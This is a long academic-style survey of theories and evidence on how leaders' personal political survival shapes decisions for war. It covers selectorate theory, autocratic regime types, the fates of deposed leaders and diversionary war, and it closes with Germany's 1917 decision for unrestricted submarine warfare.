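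A ruler can also lose office after a defeat even if his supporters remain loyal, because the enemy may remove him. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon 2013) compares an autocrat with the citizens of a democracy that shares out the gains of conquest. The autocrat gains more from winning because he shares the proceeds with fewer people. He also has more to lose, because he risks losing office, while the citizens risk higher taxes. Whether he is more willing to fight depends on the costs of war and on risk aversion.

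Even a modest risk of losing office can offset an autocrat's bias. Suppose the autocrat in the war example has a one in five chance of losing office after a defeat. His expected loss from defeat doubles from 2 to 4, so he will fight only if the chance of victory is above 50%, the same threshold his citizens would choose. If he also expected prison or death after his fall, he would want better odds than they do.

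### Whether leaders with large coalitions choose their wars more carefully

The researchers who developed the theory tested five of its predictions on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. They examined how coalition size and the odds of victory affected a state's readiness to fight a war or enter a dispute short of war. When the odds were not overwhelming, leaders with large coalitions were less willing to go to war than leaders with small ones. They were also selective about lesser disputes, though less so than about wars. Leaders with small coalitions were not selective about either. The results were the same whether the researchers measured the odds on a continuous scale or only as above or below a threshold.

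The study also found that democracies made a greater effort than autocracies if a war did not end quickly, and demobilised much more slowly afterwards.

These results fit the theory well. Leaders with large coalitions should be the most careful about wars, because losing one would do the most damage to their position. But the finding about small coalitions is stronger than the theory requires, since an insulated autocrat should accept worse odds than a democrat but still prefer good odds to bad ones. In the example, he refuses to fight when his chance of victory is below one third. If such rulers are indifferent to the odds, some may be misjudging the odds, perhaps because their officials are afraid to report bad news, and others may be desperate. A study of coalition size and odds cannot distinguish these explanations from insulation.

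Anderson and Souva (2010), in *The Accountability Effects of Political Institutions and Capitalism on Interstate Conflict*, argue that many earlier studies tested the wrong prediction. Accountability should make a leader more sensitive to his chances of winning, so researchers have to examine it together with the balance of power. Their test did not support the idea that capitalism makes leaders more accountable by making governments rely more on the public for revenue. That idea predicts that more capitalist states become less likely to start disputes as their power advantage shrinks, and they did not. The same test gave robust support to selectorate theory's prediction that leaders with larger coalitions are more selective about starting disputes.

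### Whether coalition size explains the difference

If democratic leaders do choose their wars more carefully, the reason may be elections, opposition parties or a free press rather than the size of their coalitions. Coalition size is hard to separate from the other features of democracy because Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues estimate W and S from components of standard measures of democracy. In their data, W takes only five values and S only three. They call the measures crude but think them good enough to show general tendencies.

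The 2003 book tried to isolate the effect of coalition size with regressions, which hold other factors constant. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) identifies a mistake in the method. The book's measures of coalition size and democracy have a correlation of 0.8, so they largely rise and fall together. A regression that includes both attributes their shared variation to neither. The book replaced the democracy score with the part of it that coalition size could not predict, which attributed all of the shared variation to coalition size. Clarke and Stone prove that the estimated effect of coalition size was the same as if the book had left democracy out.

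Correcting the mistake changed many results. The book had reported that larger coalitions were associated with higher government spending, with a coefficient of 2.32. When Clarke and Stone included democracy and national income properly, the coefficient became −4.47, which means larger coalitions were associated with lower spending. Of the 70 coefficients they re-estimated from the book, 28 lost statistical significance and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70.

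The book treats peace as one of the most important public goods, and its results on war were among those that changed sign. In one version of the test, larger coalitions were significantly associated with more war instead of less. Using a different measure of W/S, Clarke and Stone found 10 significant results against the theory, 2 in its favour, and 17 results that were not significant.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted that the method was wrong but defended the theory. They ran new tests that avoided the mistake and controlled for the elements of democracy left out of their measure of coalition size (W). Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

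The reply is good evidence that coalition size is related to the rewards leaders provide, but it does not settle whether W measures the coalition itself or some other feature of democracy that the controls missed. Kennedy (2009) criticized the indicators more broadly in *Survival and Accountability*. Gallagher and Hanson (2015) questioned in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* whether institutional rules define a selectorate and a winning coalition in autocracies at all.

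Most of this dispute concerns public and private goods, so it does not overturn the finding that leaders with large coalitions demand better odds before going to war. But that study uses the same data on coalition size, and its explanation is open to the same doubt. The idea of insulation also has a problem of its own. In theory, a leader is safer when W/S is small because his supporters are easy to replace, but Clarke and Stone found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S in the book's data. Researchers therefore cannot use these measures to tell whether an autocrat is safe because he has few supporters or because they are easy to replace.

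### Autocrats who answer to other elites

A ruler with few supporters is protected from the consequences of failure only if those supporters tolerate it or cannot remove him. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, argues that in some dictatorships, senior party members or officers can hold the leader accountable for his foreign policy. In personalist regimes, where one man dominates, no effective group can.

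Jessica Weeks classifies regimes by who has influence inside them, according to a profile of her in *On Wisconsin*, the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine. She distinguishes leaders with influential elites around them from leaders nobody can check, and civilian regimes from military ones.

| Type of regime | Who can restrain the leader | Expected attitude to war |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | civilian elites | sceptical of force |
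| Junta | military officers | readier to use force |
| Boss (personalist, civilian) | no effective group | depends largely on the leader |
| Strongman (personalist, military) | no effective group | depends largely on the leader |

Weeks tested these expectations with new measures of regime type and data on which states started military conflicts. She found that autocracies differed substantially, and that civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. She also found that military autocracies use force more readily than civilian ones, as did two other studies from around the same time. Earlier work with a different classification gives some support too. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, note that single-party regimes tended to be somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies, and personalist dictatorships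 more prone to conflict.

Civilian machines don't fit the simplest version of selectorate theory, because their winning coalitions may be very small, yet their leaders go to war no more readily than democratic leaders. The theory can account for this if the coalition's members are hard to replace. Suppose the autocrat in the earlier example needs 10 supporters, but only the 12 members of a ruling committee can join his coalition. A member who helps to overthrow him has a 10 in 12 chance of a place in the successor's coalition, so he expects a reward of about 8.3. After a defeat, the member has received only 7.5 under the present leader, so he votes for the successor.

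The coalition is no larger than before, but a defeat that once would have been harmless to the ruler now removes him from office. A researcher who counted every party member as part of the selectorate would greatly overestimate how safe the ruler is.

Accountability doesn't always make a leader peaceful. A junta may be able to remove its leader, but Weeks argues that officers are less sceptical of force than civilians are. If the officers want a war, a leader who fears losing their support has a reason to start one. Selectorate theory is mainly about how many supporters a leader has, while Weeks also considers what they believe about war.

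Personalist rulers most closely match the insulated autocrat. In her 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks tries to explain why some authoritarian leaders face punishment at home for foreign policy failures while others survive all but the most serious defeats. Her cases include the personalist rulers Stalin and Saddam Hussein, the juntas of Argentina and wartime Japan, and the civilian machine of communist North Vietnam.

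Weeks also argues that personalist regimes are more warlike because the men who come to lead them tend to have personal characteristics that make them more likely to use force. A ruthless man may both remove every check on his power and start more wars, so some of the difference between regimes may come from the man himself. Giving him a stronger ruling committee might not make him as cautious as the leader of a machine. This also qualifies Fearon's view that few leaders with an unusual taste for risk have ever governed, since they may be rare among leaders in general but more common among those who have fought their way to unchecked power.

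A regime can also change type while the same party remains in power. *Checks and Balances*, a textbook chapter that uses Weeks's data, cites contemporary China as a non-democracy with several centres of power. Zeilberger notes that Hu Jintao left the party largely intact during his decade in charge, but that Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has sent many top officials to prison. A ruler who removes the colleagues who could have punished him for a failed war may gain protection that his predecessors lacked.

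## How the fate awaiting a fallen leader affects the choice of war

A ruler whose colleagues cannot vote him out may still fall to a coup, which usually ends worse for him than a vote would. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), build a theory of war on this difference. The leader in Goemans and Fey's earlier theory cares only about whether he keeps his office, but here he also cares about how he would lose it and what would happen to him afterwards. Two leaders with the same chance of losing office may therefore choose differently between war and peace.

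The theory distinguishes between leaders who lose office through an accepted procedure, such as an election, term limit or resignation (regular removal), and those who lose it through a coup, revolt, assassination or foreign force (forcible removal).

### What happens to leaders after they fall

Between 1919 and 2003, 1,485 leaders lost office by regular means, and 93% of them came to no harm. Of the 489 who lost it by force, only 20% came to no harm, while 40% went into exile, 23% went to prison, and 17% were killed. Punishment was about eleven times as common after forcible removal as after regular removal.

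A rough calculation shows how much the manner of removal could matter to a leader. Suppose he values his office at 10 and counts exile as a further loss of 10, prison as 20 and death as 50. On the historical frequencies, his average loss, including the office, is about 27 if he is removed by force. It is about 11.5 if he is removed by regular means, assuming the 7% who are then punished fare as badly as leaders punished after a coup. The weights are invented, and the gap would be wider for a leader who feared death more.

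The gap does not mean that a dictator could save himself by resigning. Most regular removals happen where losing office is normal and safe, so he might do much worse than the 93% suggests. Leaders who expect to retire in peace also have less reason to stay until someone forces them out, so some of the difference in fates may be a cause of how leaders leave office rather than a result of it.

Losing a war is also dangerous for a leader. Chiozza and Goemans count 49 leaders who lost a war, and 19 of them (39%) were punished within a year. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from a quarter to a half, but even a quarter is well above the 7% for leaders who leave office by regular means. Idi Amin of Uganda fled into exile in 1979 when Tanzanian troops took his capital. Saddam Hussein, however, kept power for twelve years after losing the war over Kuwait in 1991.

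Going to war therefore adds a new danger for a leader who expects a quiet retirement, but not for one who already expects a coup.

### Three ways that insecurity affects the choice

Chiozza and Goemans call the first mechanism "peace through insecurity". Leaders who expect regular removal have much to lose from a conflict and little to gain, because a victory may not keep them in office. Churchill lost the British election of July 1945, weeks after Germany's surrender, and George H. W. Bush lost the American election of 1992, the year after he drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The gains of a conquest may also arrive after such a leader has left office, so he bears the burden of the war while his successor benefits.

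Suppose a prime minister has a 90% chance of losing the next election. Victory in a war would reduce that to 20%, which is a generous assumption. Defeat would make his removal certain, with a 30% chance that it came by force. With the costs above, his average cost is about 10.4 under peace, 2.3 after victory and 16.2 after defeat, so he will fight only if his chance of victory is above 42%. If victory reduced his chance of losing the election only to 75%, he would need a 77% chance of winning the war.

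The second mechanism is fighting for survival, in which the war itself weakens the people who might overthrow the leader. He can send restless officers to a distant front, seize money to pay his guards, or destroy the camps where his exiled opponents train. Suppose a ruler faces a 50% chance of a coup in peacetime, but 30% after a victory and 45% after a defeat, because even a lost campaign would use up the regiments he fears most. He is better off fighting, whatever his odds of winning.

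Chiozza and Goemans study Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918 in detail. Such wars were likely in the region because exiles could raise a force in one small republic and march on the next, which gave a president a reason to attack the neighbour who sheltered them. The five Central American governments recognised the problem, and in a treaty they signed in Washington in 1907, they agreed to keep the leaders of political refugees away from the borders of countries those leaders might disturb.

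The third mechanism, gambling for survival, depends on truncated punishment. For example, a dictator might face a 90% chance of violent overthrow if he stays at peace. Victory would reduce it to 20%, and defeat would make it certain. Since defeat adds only ten percentage points to his risk, he will fight if his chance of victory is above 12.5%.

| Leader | Danger if he keeps the peace | After victory | After defeat | Lowest chance of victory he accepts |
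|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | 90% chance of losing an election | 20% | removal certain, 30% of the time by force | 42% |
| Dictator gambling for survival | 90% chance of overthrow | 20% | overthrow certain | 12.5% |
| Dictator fighting for survival | 50% chance of overthrow | 30% | 45% | any chance at all |

The prime minister and the gambling dictator are equally likely to lose office in peacetime and would benefit equally from victory. The prime minister is more careful only because defeat could bring him a worse fate than the one he already expects. If losing a war could be no worse for him than losing an election, he too would fight at any chance of victory above 12.5%. Goemans and Fey's earlier model, with its S-shaped chance of survival, does not distinguish between these two leaders.

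Of the three mechanisms, only gambling for survival is gambling for resurrection in the strict sense. A ruler who fights for survival does not need a long shot and may want a war with predictable results. The distinction matters for anyone trying to stop him, because closing the camps across the border would remove his reason to fight, but not that of a dictator whose enemies are in his own palace guard. The mechanisms can overlap. Amin's invasion of Tanzania led to his overthrow, and on one common account he ordered it partly because his army was mutinous and he wanted to keep it occupied.

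### Why the simple model predicted the wrong thing

Chiozza and Goemans found in *Peace Through Insecurity* (2003) that leaders who were more likely to lose office started fewer conflicts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if leaders gambled when they were about to lose office.

Earlier studies were poorly placed to notice this. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, point out that theories of diversionary war are about leaders who want to stay in power, while the great majority of tests compare countries, or countries in particular years. A country with high inflation might have a president who has just won a landslide or one who is about to lose office. Such tests treat the two cases the same, so they leave out the leader's political position, which is central to the theory.

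They also object that almost no one had modelled both how a leader's risk of losing office may affect whether he starts a conflict and how the conflict may affect that risk. Suppose insecure rulers start wars, and the wars make them secure. A researcher who compares how warlike rulers were with how secure they were at the end of the year will find that warlike rulers are safe, and may conclude that insecurity makes rulers peaceful. If wars instead provoke coups, the researcher will find that warlike rulers are in danger, even if none of them felt threatened beforehand.

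The 2003 result makes more sense once the two kinds of removal are separated. About three quarters of the leaders who lost office between 1919 and 2003 did so by regular means. A test that lumps all removals together can easily miss the smaller number of rulers who fight because they fear a coup, because the cautious majority outweighs them. But this explanation came after the surprising result, and the 2011 test draws on much of the same history, so it is weaker confirmation than a correct prediction about cases nobody had yet examined.

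### What the test found

The 2011 study covers 342 international crises. Its simultaneous-equation design estimates the causes of crises and the causes of leaders' removal together, which allows for influence in both directions.

One part of such a design estimates each leader's risk of regular and forcible removal from facts about him and his country. Another part estimates whether he starts a crisis, using those predicted risks rather than what actually happened to him. Because a crisis can also change his risk of removal, the design needs at least one fact that affects his hold on office without affecting his foreign policy in any other way. A drought that made coups more likely would work, provided it did not also cause a dispute with a neighbouring country over water. Without such a fact, even elaborate equations cannot separate cause from effect.

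Chiozza and Goemans report these estimated chances of starting a crisis. A mixed regime is one that combines democratic and autocratic features.

| Regime | What changes | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | risk of forcible removal goes from low to high | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| Autocracy | risk of regular removal goes from low to high | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Mixed regime | chance of forcible removal goes from one in ten to three in ten | 8.1% | 13.6% |

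All three changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but their sizes differ. Fear of a coup raises an autocrat's chance of starting a crisis by about a third, or 2.2 percentage points, while fear of regular removal reduces it by about nine tenths. For autocrats, the evidence for peace through insecurity is therefore stronger than the evidence that those who fear a coup start crises. Fear of forcible removal has a larger effect in mixed regimes, where it raises the chance of a crisis by about two thirds.

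On these estimates, 69 of every 1,000 autocrats at low risk of forcible removal would start a crisis, compared with 91 of every 1,000 at high risk. The danger accounts for 22 extra crises, but 909 of the 1,000 endangered rulers would start none. A dictator's fear of a coup is therefore, by itself, a rather weak guide to whether he is about to attack anyone.

A crisis is also a much smaller step than the gambles in the theory. Many crises end without fighting, and a ruler can start one by moving troops or issuing an ultimatum, then back down. The estimates show that leaders who fear a violent end are somewhat readier to provoke a confrontation, but not that they accept gambles whose average result for the nation is terrible. Showing that would require knowing what odds each leader thought he faced.

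The estimates also do not distinguish fighting for survival from gambling for survival, because both predict more crises when the risk of forcible removal is high. The difference again depends on what the leader expected to happen to him if he lost. He was fighting for survival if he thought that even a failed campaign would leave fewer plotters, and gambling if he thought that defeat would bring him down but that he would be removed anyway.

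The risks in the test are estimates, and they may differ from the risks that rulers perceive. A ruler who has read an intercepted letter between two of his generals knows something the regression leaves out, and a ruler whose police flatter him may feel safe on the eve of a coup. Random errors usually make a real effect look smaller than it is, so the modest figure for autocrats could be too low. It could also be too high. As with Weeks's personalist rulers, the leader's character may be the real cause, since a ruthless leader may both provoke plots against himself and pick fights abroad.

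### Whether defeat threatens an autocrat more or less

Selectorate theory holds that autocrats start riskier wars because defeat threatens them less than it threatens democratic leaders, whereas the account based on leaders' fates holds that defeat can threaten autocrats more. *Democracy, Autocracy and the Likelihood of International Conflict* (Tangerås 2008) takes the first view to its extreme, with a model in which no autocrat ever loses office for a foreign policy failure.

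His reasoning starts from what supporters can credibly threaten. Once a war is over, the ruler and his challengers all offer the same policies, so the only reason to replace the ruler would be to punish him. Voters can do that without losing or risking anything. Members of an autocrat's circle would have to risk their lives for no practical benefit, so they leave him in power, and he knows beforehand that they will.

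The ruler in this model bears none of the direct burden of fighting but shares in what the country wins or loses. Suppose victory is worth 10, defeat is worth −10, and the fighting itself subtracts 4 for everyone else whichever side wins. If the enemy will not attack first, the nation wants war only when the chance of victory is above 70%. An autocrat fights whenever it is above 50%. A democratic leader who values his office at 10, and would lose it only after a defeat, fights only when it is above about 67%, close to the nation's threshold.

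Tangerås adds that caution on one side encourages caution on the other. A leader knows that his enemy will attack only when the enemy is strong, which is when the leader would probably lose. If the enemy becomes more peaceful, the leader can avoid some of those losing wars, but only if he does not start a war himself, so he has more reason to hold back. Two democracies should therefore be the most peaceful pair, two autocracies the most dangerous, and a mixed pair somewhere in between. This ordering matches the historical frequencies that Tangerås cites from Stuart Bremer: 0.70 wars per thousand observations for pairs of non-democracies, 0.18 for mixed pairs and 0.05 for pairs of democracies.

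Jackson and Morelli's theory of political bias gives that ordering only if countries can pay each other for peace. In their model, a leader's own bias determines whether he wants war, so without payments an unbiased leader is as likely to attack a democracy as an autocracy. Tangerås's model gives the right order even though it assumes that payments are impossible.

The model's weak point is its assumption that nobody will take the risk of removing an autocrat. Force ended the rule of 489 leaders in 85 years. In the model, supporters remove a ruler only to punish him, but a general who leads a coup usually wants the ruler's job, and that may be worth the risk. He also has a reason to jail, exile or kill the man he overthrows, who might otherwise come back with an army. Because autocrats are hard to remove, they may lose power less often but fare worse when they do.

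Debs and Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that a leader makes concessions more readily when the result of a dispute has little effect on his hold on office, and when losing office would not hurt him much. Compared with dictators, democratic leaders' hold on office depends less on the result of a war, and they fare better after losing office. They are therefore better able to make concessions and avoid fighting, especially against each other.

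A simplified version of the idea fits Fearon's $100 dispute, with its even odds and its $20 cost to each side. Suppose each extra dollar for the country raises a dictator's chance of staying in power by one percentage point, and he would give $300 of the nation's money to avoid his fall, because he expects prison. An extra dollar for the country is then worth a further $3 to him personally. Let m be this personal bonus per dollar. The leader accepts a share x if

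(1 + m) × x ≥ (1 + m) × 50 − 20

so the least he will take is 50 − 20/(1 + m). With no bonus this is $30, as in Fearon's original example. For the dictator, m is 3 and the minimum is $45. Now take a democratic leader who would give only $100 to keep office, and whose chance of keeping it rises by just a fifth of a point with each dollar. His m is 0.2, and he will settle for about $33.

| Pair of leaders | Splits both prefer to war (first leader's share) | Width of the range |
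|---|---|---|
| Two democrats | $33 to $67 | about $33 |
| Dictator and democrat | $45 to $67 | about $22 |
| Two dictators | $45 to $55 | $10 |

The fighting costs $20 in every case, but that matters less to a leader with so much at stake. Even the two dictators would both prefer some settlements to war, so high personal stakes alone do not cause a war here. They do narrow the range of such settlements, which leaves less room for error. If one side overestimates the other's weakness by $10 and bases its demand on that estimate, the demand may still fall within the range when both leaders are democrats, but may well fall outside it when both are dictators.

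The settlement the dictator would accept depends on both the harshness of his fate and how much his tenure depends on the result. If his fate stayed as harsh but his tenure depended on the result as little as the democrat's does, his m would fall to 0.6 and he would settle for $37.50.

Harsh consequences for losing office discourage a secure ruler from starting a fight, but they can also make a ruler already in a dispute less willing to compromise. The autocrat in the earlier example, who had a one in five chance of losing office after a defeat, could keep everything he had by staying at peace, so he had reason to be cautious. Debs and Goemans's leader has to give something up to get peace, and the concession may itself bring him down if it looks like weakness.

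The two camps also seem to disagree about whether defeat endangers a democrat or an autocrat more, partly because they measure different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that a democratic leader has a 40% chance of leaving office within two years at peace and a 50% chance after a lost war, while an autocrat's chance rises from 10% to 35%. The democrat is more likely to be out of office after a defeat, as selectorate theory predicts. But defeat adds only 10 points to the democrat's risk and 25 to the autocrat's, and a leader deciding whether to fight should care about the added risk. Because democratic leaders often lose office even without a defeat, their high rate of removal after one is a poor measure of how much the defeat contributed.

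Debs and Goemans ask the better question here because they consider both how much the result matters and what happens to the leader afterwards. Their account is still compatible with insulation, and Saddam Hussein's survival after 1991 is hard to explain without it.

### The record on diversionary war

Most statistical work on leaders' private motives for war has asked whether trouble at home leads to conflict abroad, and the results have been inconsistent for decades. In his review of the field, *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989), Jack Levy noted that historians had described many cases in which rulers seemed to fight for domestic reasons, but statistical studies had found no consistent relationship.

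American presidents have received the most attention. Ostrom and Job (1986), in *The President and the Political Use of Force*, found that domestic political conditions influenced presidents' decisions to use force after the Second World War. Gowa (1998), in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, studied the years from 1870 to 1992 and found that neither the election calendar nor the party balance in government affected how often the United States used force. Hess and Orphanides's finding about first-term recessions supports Ostrom and Job's view that domestic conditions matter.

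These studies measure different kinds of domestic trouble, such as a recession or an approaching election, and different military actions, from a show of force by a few ships to a war. Researchers who can choose among these measures will sometimes find a connection by luck, which may explain some of the disagreement among the studies.

If Chiozza and Goemans are right, the United States is also a poor place to look for the effect. A president who loses an election can retire safely, so their theory predicts that he will not take large risks abroad to stay in office. A weak or absent effect among presidents is therefore no evidence against the theory. The same applies to *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (Leeds and Davis 1997), which examined 18 industrial democracies and found no consistent link between a government's economic or electoral troubles and the disputes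 it started.

*Democratic Diversions* (Gelpi 1997) found that democracies responded to unrest by using force abroad, while authoritarian governments tended to repress it and were then less likely to use force against other countries. A dictator who fears a revolt can use the police to suppress it, which is often cheaper and safer than invading a neighbour. The theory of leaders' fates explains why he would be willing to fight, but it is less able to explain why he would choose to fight when he has other ways to survive. The option of repression may be one reason the estimated effect of forcible removal on autocrats is small.

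Police are less useful against a coup, since the plotters may command them. Two studies of coups give some support to the fighting-for-survival argument. *When War Helps Civil-Military Relations* (Piplani and Talmadge, 2016) found that prolonged wars between states reduced the risk of a coup, and *External Threats and Political Survival* (Arbatli and Arbatli, 2016) found that leaders involved in military disputes faced fewer coup attempts. If conflict does protect a ruler from his officers, he has a motive to seek it, but he may not act on it. Rulers who are terrified of their own armies may avoid wars that would require them to arm and train those armies properly.

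### Newer data and designs

Since 2020, researchers have broadened what they count as diversion. In *Diversionary Cheap Talk*, Erin Baggott Carter (2020) studied what American presidents said about other countries between 1945 and 2010, and found that their language was harsher when economic conditions were poor. A hostile speech takes little effort and carries little risk. If leaders can get some of the benefit of a confrontation this way, studies that count only uses of force will miss much of the diversion. The finding also weakens the inference that a leader with a motive for diversion will go to war, because a leader can denounce an enemy without fighting.

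Rachel Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, tested whether foreign threats make people rally round the flag. She combined a long record of speeches in the American Congress with a survey experiment, which lets the researcher control who hears about a threat and so avoids reverse causation. She found little sign that foreign threats reduce division between the parties. A president who counted on a crisis to win over his opponents would probably be disappointed, though he might still hope to rally his own side.

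Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) improved the record of how leaders fall. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* distinguishes coups that overthrow a whole regime from coups that replace only the leader. The difference could matter a great deal to the leader's supporters, who may accept his removal and leave him to face the danger alone if the regime will survive him. If the regime will fall with him, they share his reasons to gamble, so the people best placed to restrain him no longer want to.

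*Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) similarly records how and why leaders left office by legal means. Winning a war might save a prime minister whose party is about to depose him, but it cannot save a president who has reached his term limit. A test that counts both as regular removals will average a leader who has much to gain from a war with one who has nothing to gain.

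## Wars explained as leaders' gambles: Germany in 1917 and Argentina in 1982

Learning what a leader expected to happen to him if he lost requires a close look at particular decisions, because statistics on hundreds of leaders cannot show it. The best-documented cases that may have been gambles come from wars already under way. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans asks why some leaders keep fighting after they learn they are losing, while others make peace.

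His answer depends on how a regime treats the people it shuts out of power. A dictator with a strong police force can survive a modest defeat, because he can still suppress anyone who objects. A democratic leader may lose an election after a modest defeat, but he remains safe. The leader of a partly repressive regime is worse off than either, because he has excluded and angered much of the population but lacks the force to hold it down after a failed war. Even a modest defeat may bring him revolution, followed by exile, prison or death, which is much the same as what a catastrophic defeat would bring.

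In the earlier example, the invented penalty for a leader is 10 if he loses office safely and about 27 on average if he loses it by force. Suppose he can accept a modest defeat now or fight on. If he fights on, he either wins and suffers no penalty, or meets with disaster and is violently overthrown.

| Leader | Cost to him of a modest defeat | Cost to him of a disaster | Lowest chance of victory at which he fights on |
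|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0 | 27 | none short of certainty |
| Democrat | 10 | 27 | 63% |
| Leader of a partly repressive regime | 27 | 27 | any chance at all |

The leader in the last row may also raise his war aims as his prospects get worse. In ordinary bargaining theory, a side that learns it is weaker than it thought should ask for less. But this leader needs a settlement that makes up for his people's losses, which grow as the war continues. If they lose 10 units a year, a peace that gains them 10 might have saved him after one year, but after three years he needs 30.

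### The peace moves of December 1916

Germany is the main test of this argument. By late 1916 its armies were holding, but its enemies had more people and more money, and the British navy was blockading its ports. According to *Germany 1917* (Terraine, 1987), the German army suffered at least 1.4 million casualties in 1916.

The navy wanted to answer the blockade with unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. The law of the sea required a warship to stop an unarmed merchant ship, search it and make the crew safe before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target. Germany had tried harsher methods in 1915 and 1916 and backed down each time after American protests. In March 1916 the Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had persuaded the Emperor to overrule the generals and admirals, who wanted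 to go further.

The best account of what happened next is a parliamentary inquiry of 1920, reprinted with several participants' memoirs in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026). Since the summer, Bethmann Hollweg had been encouraging President Wilson to call for peace talks. Wilson hesitated, and on 12 December Germany and its allies made their own peace offer without telling him first. Bethmann Hollweg told the inquiry that he had wanted two chances at peace talks, and that a promising reply would have let him resist the submarine campaign.

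Bethmann Hollweg (1916), in *Das deutsche Friedensangebot vom 5. Dezember 1916*, a confidential note to a Prussian envoy, also wrote that a rejection of the peace offer would spur the nation to greater effort, because Germans would see that only the enemy was prolonging the war. On 31 January he then told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that Germany's opponents alone were to blame for continuing the war.

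Wilson then asked both sides to state their terms. Lloyd George, the new British Prime Minister, answered on 19 December by demanding complete restitution, full reparation and effectual guarantees. For him, this included breaking the power of Prussia's military caste. Goemans and Fey compare this demand to asking Germany's rulers to sign their own death warrant. Germany replied to Wilson on 26 December without naming any terms.

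Wilson's adviser Edward House tried again, asking for the terms in confidence. On 4 January Bethmann Hollweg drafted a telegram that gave the main points, but he never sent it. Three days later the foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a stalling reply. The army command had struck out a pledge about restoring Belgium before it went. On 9 January the Emperor, the generals and the Chancellor met at army headquarters in Pless and agreed to begin the campaign on 1 February.

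When Wilson renewed his offer in late January, some submarines had already sailed, and the navy told the Chancellor it could not recall them. The inquiry doubted the navy's claim, but thought nobody with the power to stop the campaign would have done so anyway.

### The navy's forecast

The generals and admirals relied on a memorandum of 22 December by the chief of the naval staff. Holtzendorff (1916) estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping kept Britain supplied, including about 3 million tons from neutral countries. If submarines could sink ships without warning, he expected them to destroy 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and to scare off two fifths of the neutral shipping, another 1.2 million tons. He did not believe that Britain could bear the total loss of 4.2 million tons, or 39% of the shipping that supplied it. He estimated that a campaign under the existing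 restrictions would cut shipping by only about 18%.

The 1916 harvest had been poor around the world, so Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up more ships. Holtzendorff therefore wanted to start the submarine campaign by 1 February and finish before the new harvest in August. He promised that Britain would sue for peace within five months.

He accepted that the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. He thought this serious enough that Germany should take every step to avoid it, but argued that the Americans could make little difference in time, because their troops needed ships to cross and their money could not replace ships. He expected them to want peace once Britain gave up, so that they could resume trade.

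The army expected American entry too. On 8 January Field Marshal Hindenburg, who headed the army command, told the naval and military chiefs that they were counting on war with America and had prepared for it. In one version of his words, he added, "The situation cannot get any worse." He was talking about Germany's situation, though a leader whose punishment is truncated might say the same about his own. If Hindenburg was right about Germany, the campaign was a reasonable risk for the whole nation.

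The submarines sank almost exactly as much shipping as Holtzendorff had predicted. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, puts the average at 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two. But Britain did not sue for peace. It ploughed up grassland, mixed other flours into its bread and gave grain priority over other cargoes. It needed 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry. From the summer of 1917, merchant ships crossed in convoys with naval escorts, and of the 95,000 ships that sailed this way, only 393 were lost.

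The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and by the summer of 1918 it had half a million soldiers at the front. Germany asked for an armistice that autumn. The Emperor fled to the Netherlands, but Hindenburg kept his reputation and won the presidency in 1925.

### What Germany's rulers feared at home

Germany's strategy was risky, and it failed. For it to count as a gamble for resurrection, Goemans and Fey have to show that Germany's rulers could not have survived politically under the peace they might otherwise have had.

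Before the First World War, the Social Democrats became the largest party in the Reichstag, with 110 seats. Many conservatives thought that working with them would bring social and political changes they could not accept. The war made the problem more urgent, because workers were fighting and going hungry for a state they had little say in running. The government could reward them with political reform, which it did not want, or with the spoils of victory.

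German generals, industrialists and professors warned of an "insufficient peace" that would leave the people with nothing but higher taxes, and many thought it would bring down the monarchy. The government planned to settle loyal Germans on a strip of annexed Polish land and to make the enemy pay for the war. Some workers' organisations did want an indemnity and land, so the plan to buy off workers had some basis.

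Britain's rulers faced similar pressure but yielded to it, and in 1918 Parliament more than doubled the electorate. Goemans and Fey argue that British leaders could therefore survive a wider range of outcomes, while Germany's needed gains that outweighed the war's losses.

The German war aims of December 1916 fit this argument fairly well. Germany demanded more money from Belgium, as well as Belgian raw materials, but it dropped its demand to control the Flemish coast and was prepared to restore Belgium on conditions. These terms would have given it more to share out at home but less that would help it fight another war. This counts against the rival explanation that Germany kept fighting because it did not trust its enemies to keep a peace.

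After the Allies rejected Germany's peace offer, the Emperor said that he too would have to change his aims. He said there would be no more concessions to France or Belgium and that the Flemish coast would come under German rule, though he may simply have been angry.

There is a larger difficulty with the evidence. Most of it shows what the ruling class as a whole feared over several years. It does not show that anyone decided on the submarine campaign in January 1917 for fear of revolution. The inquiry of 1920 had socialists among its members and no reason to protect the fallen regime, yet fear of revolution does not appear in its account of the causes. Six of its seven members blamed the desire for an outright victory and the belief that submarines would deliver one quickly. (The seventh complained that the others had mixed facts with judgments.)

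### Other explanations of the German decision

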